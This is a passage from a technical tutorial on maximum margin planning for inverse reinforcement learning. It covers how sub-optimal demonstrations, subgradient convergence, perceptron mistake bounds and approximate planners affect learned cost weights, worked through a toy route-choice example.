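*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli et al.) states that slack allows MMP to compute a "nontrivial and informative reward vector" even when the expert is imperfect, and presents this as MMP's advantage over feature matching. This is true of the three-to-one mixture but not of D alone, for which both methods give zero weights. Slack guarantees that a solution exists, but whether that solution contains any information depends on the other demonstrations and on which routes have the highest loss.

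D can still serve as evidence, though. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) limit the shortfall instead of penalizing it. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how sub-optimal they are, and the method keeps every reward that respects all the bounds. In the town, with the weights scaled so that a + b = 1, a declared bound of 1 on D requires 2a ≤ 1. Every remaining pair has b at least as large as a, so E is an optimal route under all of them, even though nobody demonstrated it.

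The declared bound makes it possible to infer this much from one bad morning. With a bound of 1.2, a can be as high as 0.6, which makes B the best route. With a bound of 0.9, no weights are feasible. Kim and colleagues warn that degenerate rewards, such as one that is equal everywhere, can remain in the set, so they still need another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. MMP doesn't take a declared limit on how bad a demonstration is, so it can't use that knowledge when it is available.

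### How far one demonstration can move the weights

Suppose the walker's one bad morning was on C, the quick and risky route, and every other route has a loss of 2 against it. Unlike D, C is optimal under some weights, namely those that care mostly about time. Its slack is

max(0, 2 − 2a + 3b, 2 − a + 2b, 2 − 3a + 2b),

which rises by 3 for each unit of b. An E demonstration pulls b upwards at a rate of only 1 once b is above 0.5. In that range, one C therefore cancels three Es.

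| Demonstrations | Learned weights | Range of λ | Slack of each E | Slack of the other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E only | a = 0, b = 1 | up to 1 | 0 | none |
| D only | a = 0, b = 0 | any | none | 2 |
| Three E, one D | a = 0, b = 1 | up to 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| Three E, one C | a = 0, b = 0.5 | up to 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Four E, one C | a = 0, b = 1 | up to 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| One E, one C | a = 0, b = 0 | any | 2 | 2 |

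With three Es, the single C halves the weight on risk. E is still the lowest-cost route, but its lead over B and D is also halved. A fourth E restores the original weights. In the last row, E and C are each a maximal-loss route for the other, so they match each other's feature counts and the weights become zero. With more routes, the weights can also fail when the most popular route has no majority.

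In general, example i pulls on the weights with a force of

(qβᵢ/n) × slackᵢ^(q−1) × (the difference in feature counts between the demonstration and its strongest rival).

With q = 1, the force doesn't depend on the size of the slack, so a demonstration with a slack of 50 exerts the same force as one with a slack of 0.5 if their feature differences are equal. With q = 2, the force grows with the slack, so the demonstrations that fit worst exert the most force. For three Es and one C, squaring the slacks lowers b from 0.5 to about 1/3 when λ is small. The slack of C falls from 3.5 to 3, while the slack of each good demonstration doubles from 0.5 to 1. The 2006 experiments used q = 2, which was therefore the riskier choice if any of the demonstrations were poor.

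The scale β can also reduce the effect of a bad demonstration. Giving the C demonstration a β of 1/3 reduces its pull to that of a single E, and b returns to 1 for λ up to 0.5. But the designer has to know which demonstration is bad. Dividing by length, the usual choice of β, doesn't solve this, because a bad route can be short.

λ limits every demonstration's influence at once. With β = q = 1, replacing one demonstration out of n can move the weights by at most 2G/(nλ), where G is the largest possible distance between the feature counts of a demonstration and a rival. The penalty curves the objective at a rate of λ, and a single example can only tilt it by G/n, so the minimum can't travel far. Doubling λ halves this limit. It also shrinks the weights that the good demonstrations are trying to establish, since λ has no way to tell the two apart.

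G has no upper limit. If route C had a risk of 40 instead of 4, one demonstration of it would pull b down at a rate of 39. With thirty demonstrations of E and a small λ, that one demonstration would reduce b from 1 to 1/38. The planner would still choose E, but by such a small margin that a modest error in the risk map could change the choice.

Capping a demonstration's influence would require a loss that stops growing once the demonstration clearly can't be fit. The hinge loss can't do this and stay convex, because a convex function that has started to rise in some direction never levels off in that direction. MMP's objective therefore has no poor local minima, but outliers can have unlimited influence on it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many outliers there are. With a few dozen hand-drawn paths, looking through them is probably easier than giving up convexity.

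Slack can also be finer-grained. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a program in which the expert's action in each state must beat each alternative action by a margin of 1, with a separate slack variable for each state-action pair. A mistake at one junction then has its own slack, whereas MMP has a single slack variable for the whole route. The work still lists sub-optimal demonstrations among its limitations.

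### Occasional error and consistent bias

Suppose the walker takes E on eight mornings out of ten, C on one when they are late, and D on one when they miss a turning. For λ up to 0.5, the learned weights are a = 0, b = 1, the same as ten clean mornings would have given. Slack absorbs the two slips, a total of 7 over the ten mornings, so the majority determines the weights. An average of the ten routes' feature counts would shift with each slip.

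Comparable results exist for learners that train on the suboptimality loss one decision at a time. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) shows that such a learner's regret, the shortfall it accumulates over T rounds, is at most on the order of n ln T + √(Δ n ln T). Here n is the number of unknown weights and Δ is the total sub-optimality of the agent's actions. The second term disappears if the agent never errs, and it only doubles when Δ quadruples.

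Now suppose the walker takes C every morning because they have badly misjudged how dangerous it is. For λ up to 0.5, MMP learns a = 2 and b = 0, so the reward counts time and ignores risk. C is then optimal by the full margin and its slack is zero. The method has reproduced the behaviour perfectly, as it is designed to, but the mistake is now part of the reward, and more mornings of the same choice would not correct it. On a new map, the planner will choose a route that saves a minute, whatever its risk.

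The weights can't express some consistent behaviour, such as the mixed route in the park, which covers four squares of road and two of grass. Suppose the loss is the number of new squares, and the road route has two. If the mixed route ends on the last two squares of the grass route, the grass route also has a loss of 2. Averaging the two rivals gives three squares of road and two of grass, no higher than the mixed route in either feature, so the learned costs are zero. If the mixed and grass routes share no grass squares, the grass route's loss is 4, and for small λ the learned costs are 0 for road and 0.5 for grass. These weights aren't trivial, but a planner using them takes the road all the way, which the walker never did. Even with a month of identical recordings, the learned costs depend on whether the two routes share grass squares, which has nothing to do with the walker's tastes.

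Bias of this kind is common in hand-drawn paths. Ratliff and colleagues report that people often draw examples a few per cent longer than necessary, for instance by going too far around an obstacle on uniform ground. If all the squares have the same features, no cost function can make the longer path optimal. The only way to reduce its shortfall is to lower the cost of the ground, ideally to zero, which many planners don't allow. They contrast this with small inconsistencies between examples, such as a path that passes too close to an obstacle and wrongly makes the obstacle's cost seem low.

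Errors of the second sort go both ways and can cancel, but errors in path length can't, because no path is shorter than the shortest one. Suppose ten demonstrations each cross two more squares of grass than they need to. Together they lower the cost of grass at a rate of 20. A single careful demonstration that detours around twelve squares of grass raises it at a rate of only 12, so the cost still falls. Ratliff and colleagues show a similar case, in which one over-wide path lowers the cost of grass so much that the planner can no longer reproduce a good demonstration elsewhere. They conclude that slack is enough for slightly sub-optimal examples but that many real examples are worse, so they corrected the demonstrations' influence during training.

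Sorting demonstrations by slack after training does not reliably identify the bad ones. It would find the one morning on C among many on E. But a walker who takes C every day has zero slack, so the sort would miss all of those mornings. If that walker took E just once, the sort would flag that morning, even though it was the only one in the data on which the walker chose well.

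## Convergence of the subgradient method

We found the best weights for the town by hand, but on a real map MMP has to search for the minimum of the structured hinge objective. The objective has no gradient at its kinks, so Ratliff and colleagues use subgradients. A subgradient of c at w is any vector g for which

c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′.

A subgradient at w is the slope of a plane that touches the objective at w and never rises above it. The gradient is the only subgradient where the objective is smooth, but there are many at a kink, and the algorithm can use any of them.

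### One round of the algorithm

The weights start at zero. Each round has four steps (with β = q = 1):

1. For each demonstration, run the planner on the map with the loss added to the reward, and record the feature counts of the route it returns.
2. Subtract the demonstration's feature counts, average these differences over all the demonstrations, and add λw. The result is a subgradient.
3. Move the weights against the subgradient by a step of size α.
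4. If the new weights break a constraint, project them on to the permitted set. For non-negative costs, this means setting any negative weight to zero.

Suppose E is the only demonstration in the town and α and λ are both 0.1. At zero weights, the planner returns C, the route with the highest loss. C is two minutes shorter than E and has three more points of risk, so the update lowers a by 0.2 and raises b by 0.3. The projection then returns a to zero. If we hold a at zero from then on, a second round with C brings b to about 0.6. B and D are then the strongest rivals, and b rises by about 0.09 a round and passes 1 in the seventh round.

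The objective can rise from one round to the next because the step sizes are fixed in advance, so the algorithm in Ratliff and colleagues' 2007 paper returns the best weights it has found, which may not be the last ones. Ordinary gradient descent often uses a line search, which tries several step sizes and keeps the best, but Ratliff and colleagues warn that a line search can get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum when the function has kinks.

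### Constant and decreasing steps

Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper covers a constant step α of at most 1/λ. If w* is the minimum and no subgradient in the region around it is longer than C, then after t rounds

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αC²/λ.

The penalty on large weights curves the objective, so each round multiplies the squared distance to the minimizer by at most 1 − αλ. A step can also overshoot, which adds at most α²C². Later rounds shrink these additions by the same factor, so they form a geometric series that sums to at most αC²/λ. Projection preserves this bound because it never moves the weights further from a feasible point.

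The first term shrinks by a constant factor each round (linear convergence), while the second stays constant. The weights therefore converge quickly to a region of radius √(αC²/λ) around the minimum, but the theorem doesn't cover their behaviour inside it.

That region can be large. In the earlier mixture of three demonstrations of E and one of D, with α = λ = 0.1, the steepest subgradient between b = 0 and the minimum at b = 1 has a length of 2.75. The guaranteed radius is therefore also 2.75, although the search began only 1 away from the minimum. In practice b ends up within 0.065 of 1, so the bound is very loose here. Guaranteeing a radius of 0.1 would require a step of about 0.00013, and the first term would then take more than 50,000 rounds to halve. In general, a radius ten times smaller requires a step a hundred times smaller and about a hundred times as many rounds.

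In the abstract of their 2006 workshop paper, Ratliff and colleagues say their method converges linearly and criticise a rival, exponentiated gradient, for converging sublinearly. The comparison is a little unfair, because the subgradient method's convergence to the minimum itself is also sublinear.

The steps have to shrink for the method to reach the minimum. With α = r/t in round t, for a positive constant r, the 2006 paper guarantees convergence to the minimum at a sublinear rate. *Learning to Search* gives the general rule that the steps must go to zero but have an infinite sum. Steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on go to zero but add up to only 0.2, so with slopes of at most 2.75, b could never get beyond 0.55.

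The choice of r matters a lot. With E as the only demonstration and λ = 0.1, r = 10 raises b to 30 in the first round, after which b falls as 30/t and takes 30 rounds to return to 1. With r = 0.1, b takes almost 500 rounds to reach 1 from below. Ratliff and colleagues often used r/(t + m) or r/√(t + m), where the whole number m makes the first steps smaller.

### What bad demonstrations change

Neither guarantee assumes an optimal expert. The proofs use the convexity of the objective, the curvature that λ provides and a bound on the length of the subgradients. The demonstration enters only as a fixed vector of feature counts, which a sub-optimal route also has. The theorem would therefore hold whether the data were a thousand recordings of D or of E.

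Bad demonstrations change the shape of the objective around its minimum. Suppose λ is small enough to ignore. With demonstrations of E only, the slope is −1 just below b = 1 and 0 above it. Once b passes 1, every margin constraint holds, so the subgradient is zero and the weights stop moving, even with a constant step size.

Now let one demonstration in four be D. The slope is then −0.75 below b = 1 and 0.25 above it. With a constant step of 0.1, b rises by 0.075 whenever it is below 1 and falls by 0.025 whenever it is above. It can go from 0.985 to 1.06, then to 1.035, 1.01 and back to 0.985, and repeat this cycle forever. A step of 0.01 makes the cycle one tenth as wide but doesn't end it.

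However, oscillation alone doesn't prove that the data is bad. When λ isn't negligible, the penalty on large weights pulls b back below 1 even if every demonstration is E, and the next step pushes it up again.

The objective's lower bound is better evidence. D's slack is always at least 2, so the average slack in this mixture can't fall below 0.5, whatever the step size or number of iterations. With clean data and a small enough λ, the average slack can fall to zero.

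Suboptimal demonstrations can also slow learning. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* shows this for a learner that trains on the suboptimality loss, which has no margin, and averages its weights over T observations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner's expected excess loss over the true weights falls as 1/T if the agent always chooses optimally, but the guarantee weakens to 1/√T if each choice may fall short of optimal by a fixed amount.

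### The perceptron's finite number of mistakes

The structured perceptron is related to MMP but simpler, with no loss, no margin and no penalty on large weights. It plans with the current weights and changes them only when the planned route differs from the demonstration.

On separable data, the method stops after a finite number of mistakes. Suppose some weights u, of length 1, make the demonstration better than every alternative by at least γ, and that no two routes' feature counts differ by more than R. Each mistake moves the learned weights at least γ further in the direction of u, but adds at most R² to their squared length. After k mistakes, their length is at least kγ and at most R√k, so k can't exceed R²/γ². For E, the relevant R² is 13 and the best γ is 1, so the limit is 13 mistakes. If the planner returns C on the first morning, one mistake is enough, because b becomes 3 and E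 is the best route from then on.

With D on every fourth morning, the perceptron never stops updating. D is never the best route on its own, so almost every D morning counts as a mistake and lowers b by 1. After three such mistakes b is back to 0, all four routes tie, and the planner may get even an E morning wrong. With decreasing steps and a small λ, MMP would learn b = 1 from the same data.

The recent paper *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* extends the perceptron's guarantee to online inverse optimisation under similar conditions. It proves that a method that skips the update after every correct prediction makes a finite number of mistakes if a single set of weights separates the right choice from every alternative by a uniform margin γ. For the gradient-descent version, the bound is 2L²D²/γ², where L is the largest difference between the right choice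 and an alternative and D is the diameter of the set of permitted weights. In the town example, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, the bound is 52 mistakes, however many mornings the walker takes E. When the choices are vectors of whole numbers and the agent's best choice is always unique, such a margin always exists, although it can shrink exponentially with the number of weights. The paper leaves noisy choices for future work.

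Other recent bounds limit the total shortfall instead of the number of mistakes. In *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, provided there is a gap between the values of the optimal and sub-optimal choices. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proves that when the vector of d weights and the actions have length at most 1, the best achievable expected regret is of order √d for d or more rounds.

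### Why routes can keep switching

The weights can converge while the planner's routes keep changing. In the mixture of three Es and one D, the loss-augmented planner returns B or D for the E demonstrations when b is just below 1, and E when b is just above 1. With decreasing step sizes, b approaches 1, but the planner keeps switching between these two sets of routes because one raises b and the other lowers it. Only an average of the two sets keeps b at 1.

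*Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012) gives the general form of this average. At the minimum, the weights equal 1/λ times the average difference in feature counts between the demonstrations and a mixture of routes from the loss-augmented planner. The planner returns one route at a time, so the algorithm can produce a mixture only by switching between routes over many rounds.

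This switching affects only training. Without the loss, E is the lowest-cost route throughout the cycle because b stays well above zero, so the learned behaviour has settled even though the weights and training routes are still changing.

Conversely, the weights can converge while the planner's behaviour never settles. Suppose two walkers take turns giving demonstrations, one always walking past the market and the other past the church. Each route has its own feature, with a value of 1, and a loss of 1 against the other route. The learner updates after each demonstration, with a step of 1/(λt). After t updates, the last walker's route has a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 1/(λt). Both weights converge to zero, the true minimum, so the optimiser is doing well by Theorem 1's standard, but the planner changes its route after every update.

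### Learning one demonstration at a time

The market and church example is an online problem. In each round the learner sees a new map, plans a route with its current weights, and only then sees the demonstrated route. A robot that receives corrections as it travels is in this position. Theorem 2 of the 2006 paper limits the total loss of the planned routes over n rounds, for steps of 1/(λi) in round i:

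total loss ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖².

Here w* is a set of weights that, in hindsight, satisfies every margin constraint in every round with no slack, rather than the minimizer of the batch objective. If such weights exist and λ = √(1 + ln n)/(‖w*‖√n), Ratliff and colleagues give the bound as ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). Substituting this λ into the first formula gives twice that amount, but the bound still grows at the same rate. With ‖w*‖ = 1, the corrected bound is about 178 for 1,000 rounds and 2,237 for 100,000 rounds, so the bound on average loss per round falls from 0.18 to 0.02.

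The theorem also assumes that the features in each state have a norm of at most 1. Such regret bounds depend on the square of the longest subgradient, and a subgradient compares the feature counts of whole routes. Two routes of 400 squares can differ by hundreds in their feature counts even when the features in every square are within the limit. The limit must therefore apply to the feature counts of whole routes for the bound to be independent of the size of the policy, as Ratliff and colleagues say it is.

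The premise about w* is where sub-optimal demonstrations matter most. One recording of D is enough to break it. For such cases, the 2006 paper claims only a "competitive ratio that scales inversely with the margin", without stating it as a theorem. The 2007 paper is more explicit. It drops the premise and adds a term for the comparison weights' own slack:

total loss ≤ total slack of w* + ‖w*‖√(T(1 + ln T)),

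where T is the number of rounds and w* can now be any fixed weights. (The second term again needs doubling.) As T grows, the average loss can therefore remain as high as the average slack of the best fixed weights. For the walker who takes D every fourth morning, the weights a = 0, b = 1 have an average slack of 0.5. A planner that returns E every morning has an average loss of only 0.25, so the bound holds with room to spare, but it no longer promises that the loss will vanish.

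The 2007 paper also uses this result to bound the expected loss on new examples. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability 1 − δ the expected loss on a new example is at most the average slack during online training plus √((2/T) ln(1/δ)). With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the extra term is about 0.08. The bound applies to the average of all the weights produced during training, not the final weights. It doesn't depend on the number of decisions in each example, whereas most earlier bounds grew with the logarithm of that number. Like the bound on the training loss, it requires no assumption about how good the demonstrations are.

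A third result covers inexact subgradients. If the error in each subgradient is at most a fraction γ of the objective, the upper bound on the average loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), an increase of about 11 per cent for γ = 0.1. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that the errors from an approximate planner don't have quite this form.

### Three experiments from 2007

The same paper tested the method on three problems, only the third of which involved planning. On the first, the handwriting task described earlier, the subgradient method had an average error of 0.20 with 600 training words, statistically equivalent to the result that Taskar, Guestrin and Koller had published with a specialised solver. The ten repetitions took 17 seconds in total. With 5,500 training words the error fell to 0.13, so a fast solver was useful mainly because it made it practical to train on more data.

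In the second experiment, the task was to label points from a robot's laser scanner as ground, shrubs, trees or buildings. Earlier researchers had solved the quadratic program with CPLEX, a commercial solver, whose memory use limited training to about 30,000 of the 20 million points. On the same small set, the subgradient method passed CPLEX's best objective value after 1,950 rounds, or about 65 minutes, roughly as long as CPLEX took. A variant that also estimates the curvature of the objective needed 550 rounds and about 15 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because CPLEX worked on a relaxed version of the problem and the subgradient method used an approximate labelling algorithm. The subgradient method has a clearer advantage in memory use, which grows only in proportion to the number of training points.

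The third experiment used a four-legged robot with a slow, accurate footstep planner. The aim was to guide the planner with a simple two-dimensional cost map, learned so that its lowest-cost paths have the same total costs as the footstep plans. MMP isn't designed to match total costs, because doubling all the costs leaves its paths unchanged. The researchers had previously trained MMP and then rescaled its costs by linear regression. A new method, which fits the totals directly, reached a lower error within a few rounds. MMP had learned the shape of the paths better than their total costs, so its costs needed correcting even though the footstep planner was close to an ideal demonstrator.

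None of the three experiments varied the quality of the demonstrations. They support the claim that the optimiser is fast and uses few resources, but they don't test how it behaves on data like the mixture of E and D.

### Other solvers

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues describe stochastic subgradient methods, which update after one random example at a time, as "often frustrating to use". How well these methods perform depends heavily on the step sizes, and it is hard to know when to stop them. Three other solvers for the same objective each avoid at least one of these problems.

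The cutting-plane method is the working-list procedure of Tsochantaridis and colleagues, which Joachims and colleagues refined in 2009. Like the subgradient method, it runs the loss-augmented planner on every example, but it then re-solves a small quadratic program instead of taking a single step. The extragradient method, which Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan published in 2006, treats training as a min-max problem over the weights and the alternative routes, and updates both. It requires prediction to be a linear program. Planning in an MDP qualifies, but the method has to project onto the set of possible flows, so it can't simply call A*.

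Block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe works on the dual problem, where the unknowns are the proportions of the routes in each example's mixture. It picks one example at random, runs the loss-augmented planner on it and shifts that example's mixture towards the new route. The dual objective is quadratic, so a short formula gives the best step size without tuning.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues compare the worst-case number of calls each method needs to come within ε of the minimum. In the table, which omits constants, n is the number of examples, R is the largest difference in feature counts, and |Y| is the number of possible answers.

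| Solver | Calls needed | Each call solves | Main storage | Stopping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic subgradient | R²/(λε), times logarithms | a loss-augmented plan | the weights | none built in |
| Cutting plane | nR²/(λε) | a loss-augmented plan | the weights and a growing list of constraints | duality gap |
| Extragradient | nR log\|Y\|/(λε) | a projection | at least the flows on one map | saddle-point gap |
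| Block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe | R²/(λε) | a loss-augmented plan | one weight vector per example | duality gap, with an extra pass |

With 100 demonstrations, the bound for the cutting-plane method is a hundred times the bound for block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe. These bounds describe the worst case, and actual running times depend on λ. In tests on handwriting, text labelling and word alignment, the two methods that update one example at a time did much better than the batch methods when λ was large. When λ was small, even the batch methods reached a low objective sooner than the stochastic subgradient method. Block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe did well in both cases.

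In some of the tests, a weighted average of the subgradient method's weights had the lowest error on new examples by a small margin, despite having the worst objective value of all the methods. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues call this peculiar and don't explain it. It is at least a reason not to spend much computation on the last few decimal places of the objective.

### Slow optimisation or irreducible slack

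Suppose that after an hour of training the average slack is 0.5 and barely changing. The step size may be wrong, or the data may not allow a better result. The duality gap can usually distinguish these cases, and the original MMP algorithm can calculate it with almost no extra computation.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that a batch subgradient step of size α is the same as a Frank-Wolfe step of size αλ. Each round's new weights are 1 − αλ times the old weights plus αλ times the weights that the latest routes alone would imply. Blending the average loss of those routes in the same proportions, starting from zero, gives a running loss ℓ. The quantity ℓ − (λ/2)‖w‖² never exceeds the minimum of the objective, so further training can reduce the objective by at most its current value minus this quantity.

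In the mixture of three Es and one D, with risk as the only feature and λ = 0.1, the minimum objective is 0.55, of which 0.5 is slack and 0.05 is the penalty on the weights. If the current objective is 0.56 and the lower limit is 0.54, further training can reduce the objective by at most 0.02. If the lower limit is 0.1, most of the slack might still be due to incomplete optimisation.

The formula assumes that β and q are 1, that αλ never exceeds 1 and that there is no projection. The 2006 experiments used q = 2 and a planner that needs positive costs, so they would have needed an adapted version. A rougher check that works in every case is to continue from the current weights with a step ten times smaller. If the objective clearly falls, the weights were oscillating around the minimum. An unchanged objective is harder to interpret, because a step that is too small also produces almost no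 movement.

When the duality gap is small but the slack is still large, λ is the next thing to vary. In the town, a smaller λ removes E's slack but not D's. Slack that remains when λ is small comes from the demonstrations, the features or the loss, and the gap doesn't show which.

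## Approximate planners and nonlinear rewards

The convergence results for MMP assume that the planner always finds the best policy on the loss-augmented map and that the reward is linear in the weights. Linearity makes the objective convex, and exact planning ensures that the gradient computed from the returned route is a subgradient of the objective. Many robotics problems violate one or both assumptions. An arm with seven joints has too many configurations for an exhaustive search, and it is hard to list features whose weighted sum captures everything a good driver avoids.

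### A planner that misses the best route

Suppose E is the only demonstration in the town example. E takes five minutes and has a risk of 1, B takes four with a risk of 2, C three with a risk of 4, and D six with a risk of 2. Suppose also that the planner never finds B or C, because its search skips the alley where both start. At zero weights, an exact planner would return C, and the update would lower a (the weight on minutes) and raise b (the weight on risk). This planner returns D, which is longer and riskier than E, so the update raises both weights.

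That update doesn't follow a subgradient, because its plane rises above the objective. The true slack is 2 at zero weights, and the plane through that point with D's slope has height 1 at a = 0, b = 1, where the true slack is 0.

With a small λ, the weights settle at a = b = 0.5 and the measured slack is zero, although the true slack is 1.5 because of C. E and B both have a cost of 3, so a better planner using these weights might well choose B. The optimiser has converged to the solution of a problem that is missing two of its three constraints.

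In their 2007 paper, Ratliff and colleagues work out how wrong the slope can be. Let h(w) be the best augmented total, and suppose the planner always achieves at least a fraction η of it. The slope g of the returned route then satisfies

h(w′) ≥ h(w) + g·(w′ − w) − (1 − η)h(w).

The proof uses the fact that the returned route's total is linear in the weights, so g·(w′ − w) is its total at w′ minus its total at w. The total at w′ is at most h(w′), and the total at w is at least ηh(w).

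This error is proportional to the total for the whole route, not to the objective, so their regret bound doesn't cover it. On a long route the slack is a small difference between two large totals. If the best augmented total is 100 and the demonstration's is 99, the slack is 1. A planner with η = 0.95 may return a route worth 95, which is an error of five times the slack, and the measured slack is then −4. (The definition also assumes positive totals, so it doesn't carry over directly to path costs, which are negative rewards.)

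### Two ways for learning to fail

A planner with a good approximation guarantee can still make learning impossible. Kulesza and Pereira prove this in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, using two small labelling problems. "Inference" here means finding the best-scoring answer, as a planner does for routes.

In one of them, three nodes form a triangle, and their permitted labels are A or B, B or C, and C or A. There is a reward for each pair of neighbours whose labels match. Any two nodes have one permitted label in common, but no label is permitted for all three, so only one pair can match at a time. If the rewards for the three pairs are 4, 3 and 3, the best labelling matches the first pair, for a score of 4.

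A common shortcut is to relax the problem into a linear program in which a node may take half of each label. Every pair then half-agrees, and the score is (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5. This answer scores higher than the correct one but doesn't identify which pair should agree. The training data contain all three arrangements of 4, 3 and 3, and Kulesza and Pereira show that every set of weights that ranks the real answers correctly still gives the half-and-half answer the highest score. With exact inference, equal weights rank every correct answer first by a positive margin. Yet the relaxed score is never more than 1.5 times the true optimum, which is a respectable approximation.

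Ordinary path planning avoids this problem because the linear program for an MDP always has an optimal solution that is a single deterministic policy. Harder planning problems, such as visiting a set of places in the best order, don't generally have that property.

In the other example, good weights exist but the learner moves away from them. The inference method is loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange messages about their labels. On a four-node graph, it in effect multiplies the scores of two of the nodes by about 1.089. With weights (1, −1) it labels both training examples correctly, whereas exact inference would need weights such as (−1, 1). A perceptron that starts at zero gets both examples wrong, and each pass through the data changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), directly away from the weights that would work, so the updates never stop. The update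 rule relies on a higher score for the right answer making that answer more likely, and here the approximation reverses the effect.

### Searching too few answers or too many

*Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) divides approximations into two classes. Undergenerating methods, such as greedy search and the planner that overlooks B and C, search only some of the possible answers. Overgenerating methods, such as the relaxed program with its half-labels, search all the possible answers plus some impossible ones.

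Most of the theory still holds for overgenerating methods. Every real constraint is still present, so the learned weights and slacks satisfy the original problem to within the chosen tolerance. The slack also bounds the training loss, provided that the same method makes the predictions. However, overgenerating methods add constraints from answers that don't exist, which can make the solution worse than necessary. Kulesza and Pereira extend the perceptron's mistake bound in the same way, but the right answer must then also score higher than the fractional ones by a margin, and no weights can achieve that in the triangle.

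An undergenerating method can miss violated constraints, so training may stop too early. If the method always reaches a fraction ρ of the best score, the bound on the loss becomes the true slack plus (1 − ρ) times the demonstration's score. With a demonstration score of 99, a slack of 1 and ρ = 0.95, the bound rises from 1 to 5.95.

Finley and Joachims compared the methods on six data sets in which each item can have several labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels on test data for three of these data sets when the same method is used for training and prediction.

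| Method | Yeast | Reuters | Mediamill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 20.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| Linear-program relaxation | 20.5 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Greedy search | 21.6 | 5.3 | 23.4 |
| Loopy belief propagation | 24.3 | 15.8 | 22.8 |
| Same labels for every item | 25.1 | 15.8 | 25.4 |

On Reuters, belief propagation did no better than giving every news story the same labels. Greedy search did well on Reuters but badly on Mediamill, so undergenerating methods can work well but are hard to rely on.

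Weights also adapt to the inference method used in training. On the Yeast dataset, weights trained with exact inference had a test loss of 20.2 per cent with exact prediction but 45.9 per cent with relaxed prediction, because the relaxation left 84 per cent of the labels undecided. When the weights were trained with the relaxation, it left under 1 per cent undecided, and the test loss was about 20.5 per cent with every prediction method. This suggests training a robot's weights with the planner it will run on board, even if a better one is available in the laboratory.

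Finley and Joachims also trained with an exact method that they had deliberately degraded, so that it returned answers worth only a fraction ρ of the best score. At ρ = 0.9 the test loss barely changed on Yeast and fell slightly on Mediamill, but on one synthetic data set it nearly doubled, from 6.9 to 13.2 per cent. They found it promising that performance did not drop precipitously. The result is only mild reassurance for planning, because these problems have between 6 and 14 labels, while a route can have hundreds of steps.

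### Planners that search at random

In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues say that planners necessarily become approximate as the number of dimensions grows, and that many are also stochastic. They leave such planners to future work.

RRT* is a standard example. It samples random positions, joins them into a tree of collision-free paths, and reconnects branches when a new link improves a path. Its best path approaches the optimum as the number of samples grows, but any finite run covers only the paths in its tree, so RRT* is an undergenerating method. Two runs on the same map can also return different routes, and so lead to different updates.

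Smaller steps can average out the random part of the error but not the systematic part. The lowest-cost path in the tree never has a cost below the true optimum, so the measured slack is either exact or too low. Short runs also tend to produce crooked paths. On uniform ground, a crooked planned path is longer than a straight demonstration, so the update raises the cost of that ground without justification.

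Two precautions follow from the definition of slack, and both take little computation. The learner can include the demonstration among the candidates, since it is a valid route, and this stops the measured slack from going negative. The learner can also recheck routes from earlier rounds under the new weights, as the cutting-plane method does with its working list. Those routes are valid too, so rechecking them can only bring the measured slack closer to its true value.

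Other methods change the planning problem instead. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, match the demonstration over short stretches and stitch the local solutions together, which avoids searching the whole high-dimensional space. They prove that the cumulative error grows only linearly with the length of the task. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, also work in continuous spaces, and generate each comparison trajectory by solving an optimal control problem instead of sampling at random. They use a maximum-entropy criterion, but a good solver is useful for the same reason as in maximum-margin methods, because its trajectories are more informative.

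### Telling planner error from expert error

A demonstration that the planner can't reproduce looks like a mistake by the expert. Suppose the walker takes E every morning, but this time the planner finds only B, C and D. It returns a rival whatever the weights are, so the update never vanishes. With λ = 0.1, b climbs to 10 instead of stopping at 1, and the planner still chooses B or D. Judging from the predictions alone, no reward seems to explain the walker's behavior.

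Under the learned weights, E costs 10 and the planned route costs 20, so the planner missed a better route that was in the training data. When the walker actually errs, by taking D under the weights a = 0, b = 1, the demonstration costs 2 and the planned route costs 1. A demonstration that costs less than the planned route therefore proves that the planner failed to find the best route. If the demonstration costs more, the planner may still have failed, because a third route may cost less than both.

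This check works only if the learner calculates the demonstration's cost the same way the planner does. Many planners widen obstacles to allow for the robot's size, for example by averaging the costs in a window around each square. Ratliff and colleagues warn that the learner must then count every square in the window as visited. Their navigation planner can also cross squares at any angle, so the distance travelled inside a square varies from almost zero to √2 times the square's width, and the counts must vary with it. If the planner uses the highest cost in the window instead of the average, the objective is no longer convex. And if a person draws a path through a gap that the widened obstacles close, the planner cannot follow it under any weights, even though the person may have judged the gap correctly.

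### MMPBoost: learning new features

The other assumption fails when no weighted sum of the features describes what the expert cares about. MMPBoost, from Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, keeps the linear method and builds better features for it. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit linear MMP with the current features.
2. Run the planner on the loss-augmented map.
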